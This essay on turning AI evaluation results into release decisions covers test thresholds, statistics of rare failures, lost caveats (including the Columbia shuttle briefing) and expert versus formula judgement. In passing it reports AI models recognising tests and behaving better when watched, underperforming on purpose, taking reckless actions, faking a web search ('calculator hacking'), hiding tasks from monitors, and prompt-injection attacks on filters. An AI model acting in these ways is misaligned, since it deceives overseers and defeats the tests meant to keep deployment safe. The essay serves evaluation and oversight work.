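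Other researchers want to use more kinds of evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, maps of linked probabilities that analysts can update as new evidence arrives. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls for models that combine benchmarks, expert estimates, incident reports and red-teaming. Such models could estimate, for example, the chance that harm will exceed a given level within a set period. A decision-maker can interpret that estimate more directly than a score out of 100.

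### False alarms and misses

A developer that stops a release whenever the model fails any test will sometimes stop a safe model. Suppose it runs six independent tests, each of which wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time. The chance that a safe model passes all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the developer stops it about 26% of the time. To lower that to 5%, the developer would have to cut each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.85%. If it did so by making the tests more lenient, they would miss dangerous models more often.

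By the same arithmetic, several tests can catch more dangerous models than one. If three independent tests each catch 70% of them, all three miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%, so together they catch about 97%. But if the tests always miss the same models, three catch no more than one.

Real tests probably fall in between. Suppose one dangerous model in five recognises that it is being tested and hides its abilities on all three tests. Each test must then catch 87.5% of the other dangerous models to catch 70% overall.

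| How the three tests miss dangerous models | Share that at least one test catches |
|---|---|
| Independently | 97% |
| One model in five evades all three, other misses are independent | 80% |
| Always together | 70% |

In the middle case, the developer could add a hundred more tests of the same kind and still never catch more than 80%. Someone who assumed the tests were independent would think that three were enough to catch nearly everything.

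Tests can also share a weakness for ordinary reasons, such as one team writing poor prompts for all of them. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues recommend combining methods whose weaknesses are independent. For example, two written virology quizzes are likely to go wrong in the same way. Pairing one quiz with a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model makes a shared error less likely.

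Another way to reduce false alarms is to require two failures before stopping a release. With three independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate and catch 70% of dangerous models, this cuts false alarms from about 14% to under 1%, but it also cuts the share of dangerous models caught from 97% to 78%. The rule makes sense only when the tests look for the same danger, since passing a cyber test does not make a model less able to help build a biological weapon.

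### Results near the line

A threshold of 80 puts scores of 79 and 81 on opposite sides, although running the test again might reverse them. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that completes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. With so few runs, GPT-5.5's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

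Anterola and colleagues try to keep a single lucky run from deciding the outcome by triggering the safeguards only when the lower end of that range is above zero. This does not work, because under their statistical method one success always lifts the lower end above zero. In effect, the safeguards trigger if the model has ever succeeded, which may be a good rule for a serious capability.

Showing that a model has a capability is much easier than ruling it out. One genuine success is strong evidence that the model can do something, provided it did not see the answer in training. Failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that succeeds a fifth of the time would still fail ten runs in a row about 11% of the time. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that a model's success rate was below 1%.

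Even 300 failures would show only how the model performed under the test's conditions. The model may have refused, received poor prompts, lacked a useful tool or underperformed on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users often find better techniques within months of a release, and that attackers can combine one model that is good at ideas with another that is good at details. It suggests allowing for such improvements and treating results as valid only for a limited time.

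Developers can allow for this uncertainty with a safety margin, which means acting before a model reaches the level they fear. Ziosi and colleagues write that, under the EU code, the margin should cover gains in capability after the assessment, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that people may get around. They found that developers often leave the margin out.

A wider margin causes more false alarms, so its size should depend on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. The Frontier Model Forum accepts some unnecessary testing because missing a dangerous capability is worse. Koessler and colleagues favour larger margins for more serious and less reversible harms. They cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

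Two thresholds can also make the cut-off less abrupt. For UK nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could likewise require more tests or a board decision when a result falls between its two thresholds.

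### Worn-out tests and tuned results

Thresholds on test scores can go out of date quickly. In a late 2025 study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues took 55% as the best score on the Cybench benchmark. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected the benchmark because leading models scored about 93%. Once every new model passes a test, the test cannot show which models are more dangerous, and developers can no longer use it to argue that a capability is absent. For example, Anthropic reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily.

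A threshold also gives a developer a reason to aim for a result that just passes. It could train a model to do badly on the test questions while leaving most of the underlying ability intact, or adjust the test. Performance on the simulated network attack improved by up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes, and it showed no sign of levelling off. A developer that wanted a low score could choose the smaller budget. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the budget, the testing software and the number of runs fixed in advance.

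Risk estimates are even easier to adjust, because they rely so much on judgement. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single person controls the final figure.

### Committing in advance

Despite these problems, a threshold can protect a deployment decision from the pressure to launch. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to conclude that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit beforehand makes such motivated reasoning harder. CSET makes the same point about the EU code, which lets providers choose their own risk tolerance but requires them to do so before they face the decision. This prevents a company from loosening its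 standard at the last minute, but the company can still choose a loose standard at the start.

A commitment is also weaker when its details are left unspecified. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter objected that the company had dropped predefined evaluations. The commenter said staff would now design tests as they went along and send a report to a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy. Another commenter replied that the old policy had not fully specified any evaluation either. If so, Anthropic gave up less of a commitment than the first commenter thought.

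The more serious objection is that a threshold set early may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models were clearly close to a threshold, but the tests could not show whether they had crossed it, so the company applied the safeguards as a precaution. An outdated threshold can block a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. If it keeps producing false alarms, staff may also get used to overriding it.

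This problem affects some thresholds less than others. The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft appears in guidance from 1988, while a cut-off on Cybench would hardly have lasted a year. A developer could therefore commit to a long-term level of acceptable risk and revise its test cut-offs before each round of testing, publishing every change before it has results for the new model. That would preserve most of the protection against launch pressure, except when someone finds a flaw in a test midway through a round.

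## What information is lost at each stage of combining results?

Information is first lost when a grader marks an answer. A weighted average can then hide one bad result among several good ones, and a threshold hides how close the model's score was to the cut-off. Senior leaders can't consider details that nobody reports to them.

### Marking an answer

The record of a test run may include the model's reasoning about whether it is being tested. A pass-or-fail mark leaves out that reasoning, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer.

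*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured how recognisable the company's tests are. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of standard test, the model classed at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The format often made a test recognisable, as with exam-style questions. The model also thought about oversight without being prompted in 62% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 76% in another, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

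Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 runs, including all 60 in which it suspects a test but only 30 of the other 40. The 75% pass rate in those 40 runs may be a better guide to its behaviour after release, though they may also have involved harder tasks. An evaluator could look into this if they had recorded whether the model suspected a test in each run, but not from the pass/fail results alone, which show only a 90% pass rate.

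A grade can also record very different failures as the same. Anthropic found signs inside Claude Mythos 5 that the model was aware its reckless actions for a user were transgressive. If a grader records only "reckless action", readers can't tell whether the model knew the action was transgressive or made a mistake.

Two requests that both pass a test can also carry different risks. One harmful request might never work, while another works once in 200 tries, but the model will probably refuse both if each is tried only once. If users send the second request 1,000 times, it's over 99% likely to work at least once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a request's chance of working on each try its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by running the request many times, but not from a single pass or fail result.

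### Turning marks into a score

A test score usually describes typical behaviour, so it can miss some of the worst failures, which are rare. The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* quotes Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos Preview as unusually reliable and well aligned. Its failures were rare, but in some of them it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. A higher average would not reveal how serious the remaining failures were.

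Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of catching it, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

Even a perfect score therefore leaves sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing only some cases. A million conversations without a failure can't confidently rule out a true failure rate of almost three in a million, nearly 30 times the rate in the example. If a report gives a failure rate of 0% without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether it comes from 300 runs or a million.

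Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures from small tests. They estimated the elicitation probability of each query, looked at how the highest values rose as they added queries, and extended the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. These forecasts are rough, but much more informative than "no failures found". They depend on only the ten highest values, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate.

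An error bar based on sample size can miss most of the error. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the newer model's rate after release. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. One large miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this 21-fold error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

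Red-teamers are better at finding severe failures because they look for them, but their success rate does not show how often ordinary users will encounter them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tried to measure severity and frequency together. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, searches for similar prompts that produce even more extreme behaviour, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, a random prompt has about a one in a thousand chance of producing behaviour at least as extreme as the level reached after three rounds.

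Eshra and colleagues could estimate the chance of extremely long answers with as few as 200 runs. But the estimates are for artificially generated prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use. They also studied only wasteful output, such as endless repetition, so it is unclear how well the method would work for dangerous help or sabotage. For now, a developer probably needs both ordinary sampling and red-teaming, and should report the results separately.

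### Turning scores into a finding

A conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on how hard testers tried to elicit it. Samadi (2026) points out in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that OpenAI's framework therefore treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. When assessors report the result as "below the threshold", readers can easily mistake that lower bound for a statement about everything the model can do.

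Safeguard findings have the same problem. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Tests with attacks that do not adapt to the defence can create false confidence. A filter might stop every attack in a standard set but fail against an attacker who has studied how it works. To judge the finding, a decision-maker needs to know who attacked the filter, how long they had, and whether they could change their approach.

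A single label can also hide differences within a model. OpenAI rated the persuasive ability of its older model GPT-4o "medium", although only its text had crossed into medium, and only marginally, while its voice was still low. Choosing the higher rating was cautious, and OpenAI also published the separate results. But Samadi argues that people can pass on a label more easily than its qualifications. Someone planning a voice-only product who saw only "medium" would have overestimated how persuasive the model's voice was.

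### Turning findings into residual risk

At this stage, developers can lose information about how risks interact. For example, strong cyber ability and weak monitoring may each be tolerable alone but dangerous together.

Suppose a model makes one attempt to break into its developer's systems. The attempt has a 2% chance of being skilled enough to succeed if the model's cyber ability is weak, and a 40% chance if it is strong. Good monitoring fails to stop a skilled attempt 5% of the time, and weak monitoring fails 80% of the time. The attempt does harm only if it is skilled enough and the monitoring fails, so the risk of harm is the product of the two probabilities.

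| | Good monitoring | Weak monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cyber ability | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Strong cyber ability | 2% | 32% |

If the developer accepts a risk of up to 5%, it can tolerate either strong cyber ability or weak monitoring alone. An analyst who gives each problem a separate penalty would start at 0.1%, add 1.9 percentage points for cyber ability and 1.5 for monitoring, and get 3.5%, so the model would pass. But strong cyber ability makes the risk 20 times as large and weak monitoring makes it 16 times as large, so together they make it 320 times as large, or 32%. The risk could be even higher if cyber skill also helps the model disable its monitors.

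Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses a similar structure, assessing whether the model would attempt harmful actions separately from whether those actions would succeed. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also better at getting around restrictions, and people were using it with more autonomy. Despite improving its monitoring, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Someone who looked only at the alignment results would have expected the risk to fall.

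The two assessments also share a possible weakness, because both rely partly on tests of how well the model can act covertly. A model good enough at deception could appear well aligned in tests and also evade monitoring after release. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. Mythos 5.1, released later in 2026, was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Mythos 5.1 also had the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released, so a reviewer should consider those results together.

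A residual-risk rating can also hide how much of a model's safety depends on the product around it. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions, than without those instructions. A customer who builds a different product may not get the same protection.

Space engineers have faced the same problem with interacting risks. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on the loss of a space shuttle, warned that well-understood components can interact catastrophically in a larger system. From 2001, the shuttle programme no longer required Boeing, which did its hazard analysis, to consider the shuttle as a whole. Boeing analysed each sub-system separately, and the Board found that this approach could not properly identify harmful interactions.

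### Reaching the decision

A disagreement among experts may reach senior leaders only as a general statement of uncertainty. The three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed sharply about how much it helped. Anthropic wrote in the executive summary that it held its judgement on chemical and biological risks "with some uncertainty", but did not mention the disagreement. A leader who knows that the experts disagree can ask them why or consult a fourth expert.

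Simple mistakes can enter a summary too. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had rated alignment risk "low" while the detailed section rated it "very low". Later that year, Anthropic's assessment did change from "very low" to "low", and a reader of the uncorrected summary could have missed the change.

Risks that nobody tested are the hardest to notice because they leave no visible gap in the results. In a weighted score, leaving out a criterion has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a system. Williams and colleagues later showed that OpenAI could have caught calculator hacking before releasing GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, by searching simulated conversations for unfamiliar behaviour. However, they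 showed this for only one fairly common behaviour. A rare or well-hidden one would be harder to find, and old conversations may never trigger behaviour that depends on a new tool.

### Can a summary be better than the data?

An ideal decision-maker never expects to do better with a "garbled" version of the data than with the original, as the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. A garbling is any summary or noisy version that someone could produce from the data alone, such as an average of individual evaluation scores or a pass or fail. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result for anyone who updates their beliefs correctly, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to lose.

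Anyone with the full data can work out the summary and make the same choice they would have made with the summary alone. They can therefore do at least as well, and sometimes the rest of the data will lead them to a better choice. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) puts this in terms of expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Garbling the data, for example by summarizing it, can lower expected utility or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

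*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that the theorem also works in reverse. If one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. So for many pairs of summaries, each is better for some decisions. For example, an evaluator usually can't work out the worst score from the average, or the average from the worst score. The average may be better for estimating total harm, and the worst score for spotting a single dangerous weakness, so a developer can't choose the best summary without knowing what decision it is for.

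Real people may still decide better with a summary because, unlike Blackwell's ideal decision-maker, they have limited time and can miss an important result among hundreds of minor ones. The shuttle programme's list of critical items had 5,396 hazards, and managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. The Columbia board called a system of that size extremely difficult to manage, so giving managers every entry would hardly have helped.

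An expert's summary can also contain knowledge that is not in the data, such as a biologist's knowledge that a plausible-looking protocol would fail in a real laboratory. Blackwell's theorem does not show that the raw transcripts are at least as useful as that biologist's report, because nobody could have produced the report from the transcripts alone. The theorem also does not cover a decision-maker who searches the details for an excuse to launch. A summary in a fixed format can make such an excuse harder to find.

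### How much is the detail worth?

Suppose releasing a model gains a developer 10 if the model is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, while withholding it gains and loses nothing. If the chance of danger is p, the expected value of release is:

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

The expected value of releasing the model is positive only when p is below 10/110, or about 9.1%. If p is 8% in the assessors' summary, the expected value is 1.2, so the developer should release the model.

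Suppose the 8% is an average of two equally likely cases, and a detail left out of the summary would show which one applies. In one, the chance of danger is 2% and release is worth 7.8. In the other, the chance is 14% and release is worth −5.4, so the developer should withhold the model, which is worth 0. Knowing the detail raises the expected value from 1.2 to 3.9, a gain of 2.7, because it gives the developer a half chance of avoiding a loss of 5.4. Finding out which case applies is worthwhile if the total cost, including any delay, is less than 2.7.

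If the two cases are 7% and 9% instead, release is worth 2.3 in one and 0.1 in the other. The average is still 1.2, and the developer should release the model in both cases. Knowing which case applies makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't improve this decision.

By the same reasoning, leaving out a detail when combining results is harmless if the decision would be the same whatever that detail was. By this test, omitting the chemistry experts from the executive summary probably did little harm to the decision on safeguards. As a precaution, Anthropic had chosen to treat the lower biological threshold as crossed, and one low rating would probably not have changed that.

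More details of the evaluation results become useful when the developer has more options. Suppose the developer could also release the model only to vetted users, gaining 3 if it is safe and losing 20 if it is dangerous. The expected value of a limited release is then 3 − 23p.

| Chance of danger | Full release | Limited release |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| 8% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.93 |

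With only the 8% summary, full release is slightly better. But if the developer can tell the 7% case from the 9% case, it should choose full release in the first and limited release in the second, which raises the expected value from 1.2 to about 1.6. The extra detail therefore adds about 0.4 here, although it added nothing when the decision was yes or no.

The test is harder to apply in practice because the summary's writer has to know which options are open and what the missing detail could show. A detail that is irrelevant now may also matter later. Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. So evaluators should keep such details on record even if they leave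 them out of a release summary.

### The Columbia briefing

The Columbia board's report describes how an important caveat can get lost in a few hours. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came loose about 80 seconds after launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers estimated the damage with a tool called Crater, which they had calibrated on much smaller objects.

At 7:00 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers presented their findings to a manager, Don McCormack. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they stressed that they did not know exactly where the foam had struck and that Crater was working far outside its normal range. They concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

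One of the slides had the reassuring title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches and the test object's as 3. That made the foam 640 times as large, though later analysis reduced the figure to 400. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, found that the slide split 11 simple sentences across six levels of hierarchy. He suggested that a better title would have said that the test data showed the models to be irrelevant.

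At 8:00 a.m., McCormack gave the mission's managers a three-minute spoken summary of the 40-minute briefing, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the chair, Linda Ham, soon summed up the result as no danger to the flight and perhaps some repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question or requested minority views. The foam strike does not appear in the official minutes.

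The caveats might not have changed the engineers' conclusion about whether Columbia could land safely. But managers could still have asked for pictures of the wing from outside NASA. They had already turned down one such request, and the engineers had considered making the case again in a slide but dropped the idea. The 640-fold gap was a strong reason to get the pictures, so it was directly relevant to a decision managers could still make. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

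The board blamed more than the slides. Managers wanted evidence of danger before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to provide that evidence. A clearer slide might not have changed the managers' minds.

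## Do people who see all the evidence decide better than a formula?

Even if the engineers' caveats had reached Columbia's managers intact, someone would still have had to weigh them against the other evidence. Psychologists have compared people with simple formulas at this kind of task since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. But those studies were not about AI models, and only some of the conditions that favour formulas hold when a developer decides whether to release one.

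### The record of formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas at predicting things like a patient's recovery or a student's grades in the same cases. The formulas nearly always did at least as well. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts did in 6–16%, while the two performed about equally in the rest. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview data. Grove and Meehl had suggested in 1996 that experts did better in a few studies partly by chance and partly because they had information that the formula lacked.

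The formulas did not need carefully chosen weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared human judges with weighted sums whose weights were not fitted to past outcomes. Some sums used equal weights and others used random weights, but each factor always counted in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect.

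| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

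Equal weights beat the average judge every time. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four available comparisons, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance variation in that sample. The 0.19 for faculty ratings is unreliable because it comes from only 23 students, but the pattern holds without it.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. Bishop and Trout, who write about the philosophy of this research, conclude that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to replace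 their own judgement with a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to use.

### Does this carry over to frontier AI?

Developers can't reliably fit a formula's weights to past outcomes. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 past cases per criterion to reliably beat equal weights, so a formula with four criteria would need 60 to 80 earlier releases with known outcomes. If one release in 100 caused serious harm, 80 releases would most likely include one harmful case or none. Developers also never learn what a model they withheld would have done, and they keep replacing tests, so old and new scores may not measure the same thing.

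Equal weights need no data on past outcomes, and Dawes recommends them for cases where nobody can measure the outcome. The main example is the choice of a new bullet for the Denver police in the 1970s. The police wanted one that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents feared worse injuries. Each side used its own ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those criteria. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

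The choice of weights probably mattered little here. The new bullet scored better than the old one on both effectiveness and injury, so it would have ranked higher under any positive weights. The useful step was separating the factual ratings from the argument about policy. A developer can do this without a formula by asking the biology team how dangerous the model is and having someone else decide how much danger to accept.

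Adding scores also works best when a higher score on each factor means a better outcome, whatever the other scores are. Some safety results don't meet this condition. For example, a model with fewer flagged misbehaviours may be behaving better, or it may be hiding its misbehaviour better.

A formula can do well on average and still fail in the cases that matter most. In the ellipse experiment, the true values came entirely from products of three features, yet simply adding the features gave scores that correlated 0.97 with them. That is reassuring for someone ranking hundreds of ellipses, but much less so for a developer worried about one combination, such as strong cyber ability with weak monitoring, because adding can badly understate that risk.

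A developer with one finished model has to decide whether it is safe enough, which requires a cut-off that a ranking does not provide. When critics complained that correlations ignore that some mistakes are worse than others, Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, for which a good ranking is enough. That reply does not cover a decision about a single model. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between rules and doctors largely to where each draws the line for a positive diagnosis. Which is preferable for a given illness then depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

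Meehl himself gave the best-known exception to the case for formulas. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should overrule the formula. Decisive facts that a formula leaves out are probably more common in frontier AI than in college admissions. For example, the incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations fell outside its planned tests but still changed its risk rating.

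None of this shows that experts would do better. People also need feedback to learn which signs matter, and safety staff get as little of it as a formula would. Dawes calls it an "argument from a vacuum" to assume that better judges must exist because the formula is poor. The evidence fairly strongly supports using formulas to predict frequent, measurable outcomes, such as how often users will get past a filter in the first month. For the release decision itself, it supports using a formula only as a check. A developer could calculate an equal-weight average and ask its leaders to explain in writing any decision that departs from it.

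### What goes wrong when people judge together

The same expert may judge the same evidence differently on different days. In the five comparisons above, researchers also built a formula to imitate each judge. On average, the formula predicted outcomes better than the judge, because it applied the judge's own approach consistently. Formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitations overall, so the judges' particular choice of weights seems to have added little.

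Experts also differ from one another. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) reports that professionals who are supposed to be interchangeable often give evaluations that differ by 50% or more. Companies rarely notice, because they seldom ask two people to judge the same case. An AI developer could check by giving the same results to two panels that do not confer. If the panels disagree about releasing the model, the decision depends partly on who is chosen to make it.

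First impressions make this worse, because people form a view quickly, often from whatever they hear first, and then revise it too slowly, which is a form of anchoring. If a release meeting opens with the model's improved alignment scores, its leaders may read an ambiguous monitoring result more favorably than if they had heard it first.

Discussion should help when different people know different things. Psychologists test this with hidden profiles, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a version in which Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while Candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. Each of three judges sees all of A's weaknesses but only two of its strengths, and all of B's strengths but only two of its weaknesses. Every judge therefore starts out preferring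 B.

A vote does not solve the problem. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom example that also applies to a release decision. Suppose three reviewers all know the same two reassuring results, and each also knows one warning that the others have not seen. Each has more reasons to release than not to, so they vote 3–0 for release, even though together they know of three warnings and only two reassuring results. Giving confident reviewers more weight does not change the result because the vote is unanimous.

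Groups are bad at pooling information that is split among their members. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 65 hidden-profile studies, in which members hold information that others in the group lack. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split this way than when every member had all of it. Groups that brought out more of the unshared information decided better, with a correlation of 0.56, according to the review of this research in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch) found a relationship in the same direction across 72 studies and 4,795 groups.

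Groups that share all their information can still choose badly, because people discount facts that contradict a view they already hold. One team of researchers calculated that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even after a full exchange of information. People also do worse when they learn what their colleagues prefer. In one experiment, 28% of participants who were told the other members' preferences found the best option, compared with 61% of those who weren't. Among real groups, 40% succeeded when they discussed the facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first.

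Nicholson and colleagues list larger groups and accountability to an outside audience among the changes that improved neither information sharing nor decisions. Telling members who knows what improved both, as did making them rank all the options. Real disagreement also helped, but assigning each member a candidate to argue for brought out more unshared facts without improving decisions. In another study, appointing devil's advocates improved decisions but also increased personal friction.

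Nicholson and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which members imagine that their decision has gone badly wrong and explain why. In a hiring task, this improved both the information members exchanged and the decisions they made.

These experiments exaggerate the danger somewhat, because researchers arrange the facts so that everyone starts out wrong, and nobody does that with the evidence on an AI model. But a developer divides its testing among specialists in biology, cyber and alignment, so its leaders and assessors will usually know different things, and the leaders may already have a launch date in mind.

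### Estimating alone before talking

Structured deliberation is group judgement that follows a set procedure. The oldest well-known form is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful member from swaying the others.

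The IDEA protocol adds a discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe how to run it:

1. A facilitator recruits a varied group of experts and writes questions that have numerical answers.
2. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range.
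3. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss the evidence and any different readings of the question.
4. Each expert privately gives a final estimate.
5. An analyst combines the final estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

To reduce anchoring, experts give their lowest and highest estimates before their best guess, so that the guess does not limit the range they consider. Hemming and colleagues also recommend withholding background data until after the first round, because experts may anchor even on irrelevant numbers. The discussion does not aim for consensus, so nobody has to give way to finish the meeting.

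Suppose three experts estimate how many of 100 skilled attackers would get past a model's filter within a week. Their private guesses are 5, 10 and 40, which average about 18. In the discussion, the expert who said 40 describes an attack the others hadn't heard of, and they raise their estimates to 25 and 30. The final average is about 32. Averaging the first answers would have hidden the attack, which was the most important piece of information, and the expert might never have mentioned it if the meeting had begun with a colleague announcing "about 5".

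Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density and sea temperature, that monitoring programmes would soon measure. The pooled group estimates almost always beat individual ones, and the discussion and second round improved both. The researchers also note that in many fields, years of experience and recommendations from peers do not predict who will judge well, which is a reason to use a varied group rather than look for the single best expert.

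Other teams have used IDEA to forecast geopolitical events and, in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, to judge which research findings would hold up when repeated. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. All of these tests needed questions whose answers would eventually be known. An AI developer could score its experts' estimates of how often a filter fails, but hardly their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

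Time is another obstacle. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and collecting the estimates takes another two to six weeks, so a developer would have to write most of its questions before the model was finished. The protocol also covers only questions of fact. It can produce an estimate that 32 attackers in 100 would succeed, but the leaders still have to decide whether that is too many.

### Delaying the overall view

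Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony designed their Mediating Assessments Protocol for that final step. It grew out of Kahneman's work on interviews in the Israeli army, where he found in 1956 that interviewers were poor at predicting which recruits would do well. He had them rate six traits separately instead, including punctuality and sense of duty. A simple average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the interviewers' general impressions had. An intuitive judgement made after the ratings was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

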